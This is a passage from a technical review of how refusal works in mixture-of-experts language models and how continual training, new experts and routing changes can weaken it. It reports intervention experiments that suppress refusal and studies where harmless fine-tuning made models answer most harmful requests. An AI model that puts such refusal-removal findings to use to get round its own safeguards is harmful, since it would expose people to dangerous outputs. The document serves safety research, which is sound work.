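They also compared different models' solutions to the same mathematics problems. These solutions shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. Routing must therefore depend partly on how a model writes, not only on what it writes about. In another experiment, pairs of prompts had almost identical routing, but the routing of their answers sometimes stayed similar and sometimes diverged sharply. The comparisons that used the refusal prefix and the harmless rewrites covered only the request, so they don't show what happens once the model starts to answer.

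"Topic" is therefore shorthand for a mixture of subject, form and upcoming output. The evidence still counts against the idea that routers mainly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How much of refusal is in the experts?

Routing comparisons cannot show where refusal arises. To study this, Marbut and colleagues intervened on different parts of gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. They averaged a layer's output vectors separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then took the difference between the two averages. Earlier research on dense models had shown that subtracting such a difference while the model runs makes it refuse less.

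A layer's output also contains what attention and earlier layers have added, so Marbut and colleagues repeated the procedure with a difference calculated from a single expert's output. They measured success as the share of harmful requests that the model answered. At the same layer and token position as the whole-layer intervention, the best single expert achieved on average 54% of the whole-layer success rate, and all the selected experts in that layer together achieved 61%. When the researchers could choose a different location for the expert-level intervention, it achieved 78% of the whole-layer rate.

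The results average 54% but range from 1% to 100%. The average also overstates the effect of the intervention because it doesn't subtract the requests that the model answers anyway. The table converts the percentages back into rates. Each model ran without a system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer safety prompt.

| Model | System prompt | Harmful requests answered, no intervention | Whole-layer intervention | Single expert, same location |
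|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 10% | 94% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | short | 0% | 66% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | long | 0% | 83% | 13% |
| Mixtral | none | 46% | 92% | 45% |
| Mixtral | short | 8% | 77% | 7% |
| Mixtral | long | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| OLMoE | none | 64% | 90% | 87% |
| OLMoE | short | 35% | 94% | 94% |
| OLMoE | long | 52% | 93% | 88% |

In Mixtral without a system prompt, the single expert "recovered" 49% of the whole-layer result, but the model answered no more harmful requests than it did without intervention. The same is true in Mixtral's other two rows. In OLMoE, one expert was nearly as effective as the whole layer, but the model already answered at least a third of the harmful requests without intervention. The three models are too different for the average to describe any of them.

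The other 46% of refusal may still come from experts rather than the attention layers, because a layer's output includes what experts in earlier layers have already contributed. The percentages also aren't shares of a total, since in one setting a single expert at a separate location outperformed the whole-layer intervention, at 112%.

The system prompts offer a better clue about how parts of the model outside the experts affect refusal. The average for interventions at the whole-layer location fell from 76% without a system prompt to 43% with the long safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible for the refusals that a system prompt asks for, and the experts for those learned in training, but they did not isolate attention to test this. If they are right, a system prompt may preserve some refusals even when new training disrupts the experts.

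Across the nine settings, the correlation between an expert's routing difference between harmful and harmless prompts and its predicted effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Like the comparison with randomly picked experts, this suggests that routing is an unreliable guide to which experts are useful here. It is hard to reconcile with a simple refusal-expert account, in which the experts that harmful prompts reach most selectively should also matter most for refusal.

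To calculate a difference for every expert, the researchers forced each one to process all the tokens, including tokens the router would never have sent to it. As with the probes in *SAFEX*, an expert could therefore yield a useful signal merely by passing on a difference that was already in its input.

### Do these results contradict the masking results?

They are mostly compatible, because an expert can matter for refusal without being used only for refusal. Suppose one expert handles both harmless and harmful chemistry questions, and its output makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful ones. Comparing the routes of harmless and harmful questions would not single out this expert, but masking it would remove some of the model's refusals.

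*RASET* repeated the expert masking from *SAFEX* in five models, and average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 69.9% to 45.4%. This suggests that the masked experts also contribute to tasks unrelated to refusal. However, *RASET* used the masking as a baseline for its own method, and some of the drop may come from side effects of masking.

A few experts could also be important even if routing differs little on average. In Qwen3-30B, refusing and complying answers shared an average of 7.18 of the top eight experts, so they differed in 0.82 experts per layer, or about 39 across the model's 48 layers. In *SAFEX*, masking only 12 experts in a model of the same design reduced refusals. The routing comparisons averaged over all the experts, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues, who also compared two answers to the same request, searched for the few important ones. Zhang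 and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

Similar routing also doesn't mean that the same experts produce the output. Zhuo and colleagues found that in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert with the largest router weight got 23% of the weight on average, but the expert that contributed most to a given feature supplied 51% of the total. Two requests could use the same eight experts with the same weights and still depend on different ones. Zhuo and colleagues did not look at refusal features, though their method could show which experts contribute most to them.

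The strict version of each account therefore looks wrong. Which experts run affects whether the model refuses, but the router does not mainly send harmful requests to a separate group of refusal experts. The most plausible reading is that refusal comes largely from experts that the router selects for other reasons, that some of these experts contribute much more than others, and that part of refusal comes from outside them.

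How much refusal depends on routing may also vary with how developers trained the model to refuse. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that safety training of the whole model can appear to succeed because it changes the routing, even though it doesn't repair the experts responsible for the unsafe answers. Refusal in such a model would depend more on routing than it would in a model whose experts had all learned to refuse.

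### What each account predicts for a model that keeps learning

None of these experiments taught a model a series of new tasks, so the predictions below are inferred from the two accounts rather than taken from the studies' results.

Let $v$ be a direction in the layer's output that makes refusal more likely, and let $a_i(h) = v \cdot E_i(h)$ be expert $i$'s push in that direction. The layer's total push towards refusal is then

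$$v \cdot y = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\, a_i(h)$$

On the refusal-expert account, $a_i$ is large for a few experts and close to zero for the rest. Refusal falls whenever those experts drop out of $S(h)$ or lose much of their weight. It makes little difference which experts replace them or what the request is about. A new expert for contract law could weaken refusals of requests about weapons if the router happened to send it tokens from those requests.

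On the topic account, many experts have a positive $a_i$ for harmful requests on their own subjects. Moving a token from one such expert to another may do little harm if both have learned to refuse. The danger is a new expert that takes over a subject after training only on harmless examples. The router will tend to send it harmful requests on that subject too, because it routes by topic, and the new expert may have no tendency to refuse them.

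| Change during training | Refusal-expert account | Topic account |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests move from one aligned expert to another | Refusal falls if the first was a refusal expert and the second is not | Little change if both learned to refuse on that subject |
| A new expert without refusal training takes over a subject | Refusal falls if it displaces refusal experts | Refusal falls mainly on that subject |
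| Training changes the experts for a subject, but routes stay the same | Little change unless they are refusal experts | Refusal may fall on that subject |

The remedy also depends on which account is correct. If refusal experts exist and remain intact, a developer could restore refusals by sending harmful requests back to them. On the topic account, sending a subject back to its old experts would also restore refusals, but harmless requests on that subject take the same route and would lose the benefit of the new expert. To keep that benefit, the developer would have to teach the new expert to refuse harmful requests.

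A standard safety test could easily miss the loss that the topic account predicts. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests, five of them about chemistry, and the model refuses 95, including all five about chemistry. A company then adds chemistry experts, and the model stops refusing three of those five. The overall refusal rate drops only from 95% to 92%, which might be mistaken for noise, even though the model now answers most of the harmful chemistry requests.

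Both accounts may exaggerate the danger. A token sent to a new expert usually also goes to several old ones, and attention and earlier layers may already have pushed the model towards refusing. A new expert that starts as a copy of an aligned one might also keep some of its tendency to refuse. To test which account is closer, researchers could measure how often a model refuses harmful requests in each subject before and after it learns a new subject. If refusals fell only in the new subject, that would favour the topic account. If they fell across unrelated subjects while the old experts stayed unchanged, that would point to a shared group of refusal experts that harmful requests no longer reach.

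## How do continual-learning methods add, freeze and retrain experts?

To teach an MoE model a new task, a developer has to decide which experts to train, which to freeze, and whether to keep training the router. These choices affect whether routing drift, expert drift or both could weaken the model's refusals.

Recent methods mostly don't start from an MoE model. They start from a dense model, freeze it, and add small experts next to its feed-forward networks, often as LoRA additions:

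$$y = F(h) + \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\, B_i A_i h$$

Here $F$ is the original feed-forward network and $B_i A_i$ is expert $i$. $F$ processes every token, like a shared expert, so any tendency to refuse in its weights still contributes to each answer, although the added experts can outweigh it. In a model whose aligned weights are themselves routed experts, the router can bypass them, so experiments with added experts may understate how much harm routing drift could do in such a model.

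### Adding new experts and freezing the old ones

The simplest design adds experts for new tasks and freezes the earlier ones. Lifelong-MoE did this for language models in 2023. Developers also have to train at least the router's new rows.

*Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why freezing the old experts isn't enough. They worked with image classifiers that learn new classes in batches, for instance 20 at a time. The base is a frozen vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. For each batch, they add one small expert to each of the last six layers and train it together with the whole router, including the router's weights for the old experts. In the plain version of this design, the router learns only from the model's errors on the new images, so nothing penalises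 it for sending old images to different experts.

Guo and colleagues show the result in SEMA, an earlier method that adds an expert only when it detects a shift in the data. After a SEMA model had learned several tasks, its router sent some images from the first task to experts added much later, such as the sixth. They present this as a heat map and don't measure how much the rerouting itself reduced accuracy.

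According to Guo and colleagues, the 2024 method MoE-Adapters keeps a fixed set of experts, gives each task its own router, and selects the most relevant router for each input. Learning a new task therefore doesn't change the old routers, but the model has to identify which task an input belongs to. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a related method, LLaVA-CMoE, which adds experts only where trial modules show a lack of capacity. Each task has a small reconstruction network, and the method picks the router for the task whose network best reproduces the input.

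When each task has its own router, it is unclear how the model would handle harmful requests, which may not belong to any of the tasks. For example, a question about making a toxic gas might go to the router for chemistry lessons, which was trained only on harmless chemistry. Whether the model refused would then depend on which experts that router selects.

### Holding old inputs to their old routes

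Guo and colleagues' StaR-MoE keeps a single router and penalises it for changing old routes. After the model learns a class of images, the method stores the router's average weighting of the experts for that class. It also stores the mean and spread of the router's input vectors, but no images.

When a new expert arrives, StaR-MoE adds a zero to each stored preference. If the router gave a class 70% to one expert and 30% to another, the target with a third expert becomes 70%, 30% and 0%. While the model trains on new images, the method draws artificial router inputs $\tilde z_c$ from the stored mean and spread of each old class $c$. It then compares the router's current probabilities $P(\tilde z_c)$ with the target $\hat P_c$:

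$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde z_c}\left[\sum_j \hat P_{c,j} \log \frac{\hat P_{c,j}}{P(\tilde z_c)_j}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the two match. If the router now gives the three experts 50%, 20% and 30%, the penalty is 0.36. If it gives them 68%, 29% and 3%, the penalty is 0.03.

Guo and colleagues prove that a small penalty limits routing drift. For one class in one layer, their bound implies that at most $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}/2}$ of the routing probability has moved. In the second case, the limit is 12%, and 3% actually moved. But the bound applies to the full set of probabilities, so a small shift near the top-$k$ cutoff can still swap one expert for another. The bound also applies to the artificial inputs, and if routing in one layer shifts, the next layer may receive vectors for old images that no longer resemble the stored ones.

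The zeros could also make the router avoid new experts for new images. StaR-MoE therefore adds a second penalty only for experts that handle more than the average share of the new images. Ordinary load balancing pushes all experts towards equal use, which would conflict with keeping old and new experts specialised.

StaR-MoE had the highest accuracy in every comparison. At the end of training on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, it classified 61.8% of images correctly, compared with 58.1% for SEMA. On VTAB, which covers five kinds of image, it reached 93.8%, while the best earlier method reached 88.5%. It led by about 1 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks.

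Part of StaR-MoE's advantage over SEMA comes from having more experts. Guo and colleagues also tested StaR-MoE with experts added only when SEMA's criterion was met. On ImageNet-A, it then used 25% fewer experts and its final accuracy fell to 58.9%, less than a percentage point above SEMA's. On VTAB, it used 30% fewer experts and still reached 92.3%, about four points above SEMA's.

### Forgetting when the same experts keep training

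Other methods keep a fixed set of experts and train them on every task, which can cause expert drift. Xie and colleagues studied this design by adding LoRA experts to the feed-forward layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model learned eight tasks in turn, starting with ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Expert drift is distinct from router drift, in which changes to the router send old inputs to different experts. Router drift is one source of routing drift, and changes in the hidden states are another.

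To isolate expert drift, one experiment froze the experts as they stood after each later task and retrained only the router on ScienceQA. If the experts had kept the skill, a retrained router should have restored the original score. It didn't, and the losses were worst after the second and fifth tasks. So rerouting inputs to their old experts can't fully restore a behaviour those experts have lost.

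Researchers isolated router drift by keeping the experts and hidden states from the first task and substituting routers from later in training. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 0.8% to 2.1%. MoELoRA, an earlier method with no protection against either kind of drift, lost 11.9 points on ScienceQA over the whole task sequence. Router drift alone therefore seems to explain only a small part of the forgetting on this task.

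That estimate may be too low for large MoE language models. MoELoRA combines all its experts for every input, so router drift changes only how much each expert contributes. With top-k routing, drift can also leave an expert out entirely.

Much of what the experts lost was a way of answering rather than knowledge. ScienceQA requires a capital letter such as "A", but the reference answers in the second and fifth tasks are mostly lowercase. After the second task, the scorer rejected 70.6% of MoELoRA's correct answers only because of their letter case. The score rose again after the third task, whose labels often begin with capitals. In a different task order, MoELoRA scored 0% on ScienceQA, although 72.5% of its answers were correct apart from the format. Refusal is also partly a way of answering, so training on tasks in which the model always complies might displace it similarly. Xie and colleagues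 did not test this.

### How SAME limits both kinds of drift

SAME, Xie and colleagues' method, adds no experts. It trains the existing experts and the router on each new task but restricts how their weights can change. To do so, it keeps a running average $C$ of $xx^\top$ over the layer's inputs $x$, which measures how large past inputs were along each direction.

Changing the router along a direction that old inputs barely use has almost no effect on their scores:

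$$\Delta W\, V_\perp V_\perp^\top x_{\text{old}} \approx 0$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the proposed change to the router and $V_\perp$ contains the barely used directions. If old inputs look like (2, 0) and new ones like (2, 1), adding (0, 0.5) to an expert's row in the router raises that expert's score by 0.5 for new inputs without changing it for old ones.

SAME reduces some router changes along directions that old inputs use, but doesn't block them. Its scaling formula leaves changes along the strongest direction at full size, so old inputs can still be routed to different experts. A stricter version, modelled on an earlier method that allows changes only along unused directions, lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 61.7% on UCIT, a series of six image tasks. The router therefore has to be able to change somewhat along directions that old and new inputs share.

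For the experts, SAME estimates how much a change in weights would alter an expert's output on past inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W_i\, x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Delta W_i\, C\, \Delta W_i^\top\right)$$

SAME then shrinks changes along heavily used directions. If past inputs had an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, its default setting would multiply changes along the first by about 0.20 and changes along the second by about 0.87.

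SAME also turns off some experts during each task. It scales each expert's use on the current task and its importance to earlier tasks to a range of 0 to 1, then subtracts importance from use. For example, an expert with a use of 0.2 and an importance of 0.7 scores −0.5. Experts that score below 0.1 neither run nor change during that task, but SAME turns them back on for later tasks and when people use the model.

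SAME's importance estimate could miss experts that matter for refusal. SAME calculates it from the size of an expert's inputs and the weight the router gives that expert, so it mostly reflects how heavily the router has used the expert. Siddiky and colleagues found that use does not reliably indicate an expert's effect on refusal.

On CoIN, the series of eight tasks that begins with ScienceQA, SAME's final accuracy averaged 66.8%, compared with 64.0% for the best earlier method, HiDe-LLaVA. Its scores on earlier tasks fell by 4.2 points on average, compared with 6.4 for HiDe-LLaVA. On TriGap, a harder series of ten tasks that Xie and colleagues assembled, SAME reached 48.4% and MoELoRA 46.2%, after the team corrected a scoring error on one task.

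### Is routing easier to disturb in deeper layers?

Xie and colleagues also compared how heavily each task used the eight experts at different depths. In the first layer, every task used them almost equally. At layer 10, the first task gave one expert a weight of 0.225, compared with 0.125 under equal use. At layer 20, the seventh task's highest expert weight was 0.242. They conclude that routing becomes more task-specific in deeper layers, and that new training therefore disturbs it more easily there.

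The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. The weights show that the router gives more weight to different experts for different tasks, but they don't show how much one task's routing changed as the model learned others. The pattern also varies by layer, with the first task's largest weight falling from 0.225 at layer 10 to 0.148 at layer 20. Guo and colleagues apply their routing penalty more strongly in layers where the router responds most to the new task. This raised final accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.6 points compared with applying the penalty equally in every layer.

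In Siddiky and colleagues' comparison, the experts with the greater effect on refusals tended to be in later layers. If routing in later layers is easier to disturb, refusal could be at particular risk. Nobody has yet tracked how harmful requests are routed in each layer while these methods train a model.

### Using a temporary expert to guide training

*CP-MoE* (Liu, Nguyen and Salim, 2026) also keeps a fixed set of experts, called stable experts. Before changing them, it trains a temporary expert on a small sample of the new task (10,000 tokens in the language experiments). The original model and the stable experts stay frozen during this step.

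The temporary expert provides two kinds of information. The first is an estimate of how important each of its parameters is to the new task. For parameter $k$, CP-MoE adds up how much each training step reduced the error:

$$\omega_{k} = \sum_{s} -\,g_{s,k}\, \Delta\phi_{s,k}$$

Here $g_{s,k}$ is how steeply the error rises with the parameter at step $s$, and $\Delta\phi_{s,k}$ is how far the parameter moved in that step. If the error falls by 2 per unit increase in the parameter, and the parameter increases by 0.1, the step adds 0.2 to the total. CP-MoE then divides the total by the sum of the parameter's squared overall movement and a small constant.

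CP-MoE also measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the temporary expert's outputs are to those of each stable expert on the same tokens. It then discards the temporary expert without transferring any of its weights to the stable experts. The stable experts and the router learn the task afresh, together, from the full training data.

During that training, CP-MoE raises each stable expert's router score by 0.2 times that expert's similarity, so inputs tend to go to experts that already process them in a compatible way. In the earlier four-expert layer, suppose B has a score of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.2, while C has a score of 1.4 and a similarity of 0.8. The adjusted scores are 1.54 for B and 1.56 for C, so C runs instead of B.

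After each task, CP-MoE adds the importance estimates to a record for each stable expert, giving more weight to the most similar experts. In later tasks, a penalty discourages changes to parameters with high total importance, which protects what the model learned earlier in the sequence.

Liu and colleagues used CP-MoE to train Llama-2-7B on SuperNI language tasks such as summarising and answering questions. CP-MoE had the best average score in one task order (50.8, against 50.1 for the next method) but came second in another (50.6, against 51.5 for a version of GainLoRA). In each order, at least one other method had less forgetting. They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on ten kinds of question about images from VQA v2. There, CP-MoE had an average accuracy of 62.3% and 0.35 points of forgetting, compared with 60.8% and 1.77 points for CL-MoE, an earlier MoE method.

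Liu and colleagues attribute part of GainLoRA's lead to scoring by word overlap. When asked why birds need light bodies, CP-MoE answered in a full sentence, while GainLoRA answered "to fly" and scored higher against the short reference answer. The paper's examples show that this happens, but not how much of the gap it explains.

### How much does stable routing contribute?

All three methods combine a part that steadies routing with other parts. Their developers removed one part at a time to estimate how much each contributes. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training with and without the part that steadies routing. The SuperNI average also includes tasks scored by word overlap.

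| Method and benchmark | Material | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaR-MoE, ImageNet-R (10 tasks) | Images | 75.2 | 78.6 | 3.4 |
| StaR-MoE, ImageNet-A | Images | 57.9 | 59.7 | 1.8 |
| SAME, CoIN | Images and text | 50.6 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| CP-MoE, SuperNI | Text | 50.4 | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| CP-MoE, VQA v2 | Images and text | 60.8 | 62.3 | 1.5 |

The gain for SAME stands out, but it is the least certain. The "without" score is the published result for MoELoRA, which Xie and colleagues took from the earlier paper, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap. MoELoRA averaged 47.2% and 54.3% in two other task orders, which suggests that the published figure is in the right range. But on TriGap, where the team reran every method under the same conditions, all the parts of SAME together gained only 2.2 points over MoELoRA. The gain from steadier routing also looks large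 beside the 0.8% to 2.1% drop that router drift alone caused on ScienceQA, possibly because steadier routing also limits expert drift by training fewer experts on inputs that don't suit them.

In the only experiment on text alone, the routing adjustment raised the average over five runs slightly, from 50.4 to 51.0, but individual runs varied by about as much. Protecting the experts' weights raised the average more, from 48.5 to 50.4, and cut forgetting from 2.28 to 0.76 points. The routing adjustment left forgetting slightly higher, at 0.86. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Liu and colleagues added the routing adjustment after protecting the experts, but the result gives little reason to expect that steady routing alone would preserve what a language model has learned.

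StaR-MoE freezes the old experts, so its gains can't come from protecting them. Routing therefore matters even when the old experts stay intact, at least for image classification. However, the final accuracy covers old and new classes together, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from remembering old classes.

### Does the router have to stop learning?

StaR-MoE, SAME and CP-MoE all keep training the router on every new task. An earlier theoretical paper, *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this may prevent routing from ever settling. It analyses a system simple enough to prove how its experts and router develop.

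Their system has $N$ possible tasks and $M$ experts. Each task is a linear rule that predicts a number from a vector, and each expert is a single vector of weights $w$. In each round, one of the tasks arrives at random, and the router sends its whole dataset to one expert. The dataset has fewer examples than the vectors have dimensions, so many different weights would fit it perfectly. The expert moves to the nearest such weights:

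$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + X(X^\top X)^{-1}(y - X^\top w_{\text{old}})$$

The columns of $X$ are the input vectors and $y$ holds the correct answers. Suppose an expert has weights (1, 5) and the only example has input (1, 0) and answer 3. Training changes the weights to (3, 5), which fits the example and leaves the second weight unchanged. If a different task then supplies the same input with answer 1, the weights return to (1, 5) and the expert forgets the first task. An expert that handles only similar tasks overwrites less of what it has learned.

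The router's training loss favours experts whose weights needed little change and includes a load-balancing term that encourages equal use. Li and colleagues prove that the experts specialise after a number of rounds that grows in proportion to $M$. Each expert specialises in one task if there are more experts than tasks, or in a group of similar tasks if there are fewer. In both cases, forgetting and prediction error settle at a small constant. Extra experts lengthen the initial exploration and don't necessarily improve the final result.

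This stable state requires the router to stop updating. Otherwise, each task, arriving in random order, would keep changing the router even after the experts have specialised. The load-balancing term also continues to push towards equal use of the experts. Because the router adds a little random noise to its scores, a task can go to the wrong expert if the right expert's score is too close to the others. The wrong expert would then train on the task and lose some of what it had learned.

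Li and colleagues therefore let the router explore for about $M/\eta$ rounds, where $M$ is the number of experts and $\eta$ is the router's learning rate. With 20 experts and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 200 rounds. After that, they mark an expert as settled once its score on an incoming task is within a small threshold of the selected expert's score. When every expert has been marked, the router stops updating but the experts keep learning.

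The result transfers to language models only loosely. Li and colleagues report that experiments with deep neural networks on real datasets agree with the theory, but their proofs depend on several simplifications:

- The router reads the raw data, which stay the same as the experts learn. In a language model, it reads hidden states that other layers can change, so stopping its updates doesn't fix the routes.
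- The tasks come from a fixed pool and keep returning, so an expert can relearn what it has lost. Harmful requests return during training only if the developer includes them.
- The router sends a whole dataset to one expert instead of choosing several experts for each token.
- The number of experts is fixed. If a developer adds an expert after the router has stopped learning, the router can't learn when to use it.

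The theory gives a reason to worry about load balancing, which CP-MoE also uses. But when Liu and colleagues removed load balancing from CP-MoE, the model relied on too few of its experts, so its average SuperNI score fell from 50.8 to 46.0 and forgetting rose from 0.62 to 2.08 points. Developers may have to accept some risk of changing old routes to keep all the experts useful.

### What the benchmarks measure

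The benchmarks for StaR-MoE, SAME and CP-MoE measure how well a model performs the tasks it has learned. Those for SAME and CP-MoE also measure how far its scores on earlier tasks fall. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues analyse forgetting and prediction error in regression tasks, where refusal has no equivalent.

The models also limit what these experiments could show about refusal. Guo and colleagues used image classifiers, which don't refuse requests. Liu and colleagues name Llama-2-7B as their language model. Meta released the version with refusal training separately, as Llama-2-Chat, so the model Liu and colleagues started with may have refused few requests.

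Two of the papers test models on tasks outside the training sequence. After training on eight SuperNI tasks, CP-MoE averaged 35.8 on seven tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 33.8 for the next-best method. After training on UCIT, SAME scored 36.4% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, while the original model scored 33.8%. These results suggest that training on new tasks needn't damage a model's general abilities, but they don't show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

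The protections also don't cover earlier refusal training, because they start only with the new tasks. SAME's record of past inputs and StaR-MoE's class statistics are both empty when the first new task starts, and CP-MoE estimates importance only from tasks in the sequence. If the hidden states of harmful requests extend in a direction that none of the new tasks use, SAME lets the router change along that direction. SAME could then preserve the route of every ScienceQA question while the routes of harmful requests changed.

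## Can a new expert take harmful requests away from unchanged ones?

A new expert can stop an old one from running without altering it. In the earlier four-expert layer, where $k = 2$, A and B ran with scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose B is the expert that makes refusal more likely. A developer freezes all four experts and their rows in the router, then adds a new expert, N, for a new task. If N scores 1.8 on this token, the top two are now A and N:

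$$g_A = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.8}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 6.05} = 0.55, \qquad g_N = 0.45$$

B's weight falls from 0.38 to zero, although its parameters and its score of 1.5 are the same as before.

The effect on refusal depends on what N does with the token. Suppose B pushes the layer's output towards refusal with a strength of 1, and A with a strength of 0.1. The table shows the sum of the experts' pushes, each multiplied by that expert's weight.

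| Situation | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of N | Total push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before N | 0.62 | 0.38 | – | 0.44 |
| N runs and has no tendency to refuse | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| N runs and pushes as hard as B did | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| N has no tendency to refuse, but $k$ rises to 3 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

N replaces B at any score above 1.5, because a new expert always replaces the lowest-ranked of the selected experts. In a model that selects eight experts and rescales their weights to sum to one, the lowest-ranked expert has at most an eighth of the weight, so one new expert in one layer will often do little harm. The harm grows if N scores high enough to shrink the other experts' weights too, if the developer adds many experts at once, or if new experts replace selected ones in many layers.

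### What a new expert learns to attract

The router can give a new expert a high score on a harmful request even if that expert never saw one during training. In *On Token's Dilemma*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in LLaVA-1.5-7B on the eight CoIN tasks. For each new task, they added 16 LoRA experts and the matching router rows, and trained only those. By the end of training, accuracy on each task was on average 16.67 points lower than it had been just after the model learned that task.

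Every old parameter stayed fixed, so blocking the new experts would have restored the previous model exactly. All of the forgetting must therefore have come from old-task inputs that reached new experts, including any resulting effects in later layers. When only the router changed in the earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues, accuracy fell far less and routing overlap fell only from 0.933 to 0.927. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but new experts appear to cause more forgetting than router changes among existing ones.

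Zhao and colleagues studied how the new router rows learned to attract old inputs by training a model on ScienceQA and then on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. They sorted the TextVQA tokens by whether the router scored the new experts clearly higher, the old experts clearly higher, or both about equally. Training only on tokens with clearly higher scores for the new experts taught the model the new task with little forgetting, while training only on the evenly scored tokens taught it little and still reduced its performance on ScienceQA. This is probably because the evenly scored tokens resemble old material, so training on them also raises the new experts' scores for that material.

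Their remedy compares the best new score, $c_{\text{new}}$, with the best old score, $c_{\text{old}}$:

$$D = \frac{|c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}|}{\max(|c_{\text{new}}|, |c_{\text{old}}|)}$$

If $D$ is 20% or less, or if the old score is higher, only the old experts process the token during training. In the four-expert example, N scores 1.8 and A scores 2.0, so $D$ is 10% and N would not train on the token. This rule cut average forgetting from 15.44 to 7.04 points, and adding two penalties on the router's weights cut it to 4.67. The rule applies only during training, so the improvement must come from what the new experts and router rows learned.

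Zhao and colleagues measured answers to questions about images rather than refusals, but their explanation fits the topic account's prediction that a new expert will mainly attract harmful requests on its own subject.

### Whether the new expert can refuse

A developer can create N by copying an aligned expert and its router row. If the developer copies A, N also scores 2.0, so A and N take both places with half the weight each, and B stops running before any training. If the developer copies B, B and N tie at 1.5, and it makes no difference which one runs until training changes N.

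Training can quickly remove a copied tendency to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a 2026 study of harmless fine-tuning, training all of an aligned model's parameters on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 83%. The rate still reached 54.2% with the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same kind of damage in LLaMA-2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and code. A single retrained expert would have less influence than the whole-model changes in these experiments, but the results suggest that the tendency to refuse that N starts with offers little protection unless N's training data include refusals.

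Some methods don't give N even that starting point. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) start each new expert from weights that have had pretraining but no later training, and therefore no refusal training. They do this so that earlier instruction training doesn't constrain what the expert can learn.

### What still runs when a new expert takes over

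Running more experts per token would keep some old experts from dropping out. In the four-expert example, raising $k$ from 2 to 3 brings B back with a weight of 0.25. That is still less than its original 0.38, so refusal weakens even though every expert that ran before still runs. The extra expert also adds computation for every token.

Zhao and colleagues compared $k = 8$ with $k = 16$ in the plain version of their method and found average forgetting of 16.28 and 16.67 points. A larger $k$ didn't help by itself. But they kept $k$ fixed during each run while every task added 16 experts, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if $k$ grew with the number of experts.

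Shared experts process every token, so a new expert can't take requests away from them. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-relevant neurons (single units inside an expert) in four models with shared experts. These neurons made up a somewhat smaller proportion of shared experts than of routed ones, by the ratios below.

| Model | Density of safety-relevant neurons, shared ÷ routed |
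|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.63 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 0.88 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.86 |

DeepSeekMoE runs two shared experts and six routed ones for each token. If all the experts are the same size and the selected ones are typical, the shared experts hold about 23% of the safety-relevant neurons that process a token. Those neurons could preserve some refusals after the router sends a request to different experts. They probably wouldn't preserve most refusals, since masking a few routed experts in *SAFEX* reduced refusals about as much in models with shared experts as in models without them. The 23% figure also doesn't account for how strongly each neuron affects refusal.

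If N takes over in only a few layers, the other layers may also compensate. Adding an expert to every layer removes much of that protection, because the new router rows are all trained on the same data and may send the same requests to the new experts in every layer.

### Refusal before and after adding an expert

No published study appears to have added experts to an aligned MoE model, frozen the old experts and measured refusal before and after. The closest test comes from Morrison and colleagues. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts with a dense 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. It freezes the model's feed-forward networks as one expert, called the anchor, and trains a second expert beside them for a new subject.

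They trained experts for mathematics, code and tool use (calling outside software) in two ways. During instruction training, one version learned only from examples of its own task, while the other also learned from the general instruction data used to train the original model. The table gives each model's score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. It also shows the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests each model handled properly and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

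| Model | Training data for the new expert | HarmBench | Harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 52.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| With mathematics expert | Task only | 32.2 | 95.6 | 30.1 |
| With mathematics expert | Task and general | 66.6 | 98.4 | 70.6 |
| With code expert | Task only | 61.9 | 98.0 | 48.8 |
| With code expert | Task and general | 63.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |
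| With tool-use expert | Task only | 89.1 | 62.8 | 40.5 |
| With tool-use expert | Task and general | 66.6 | 99.2 | 68.6 |

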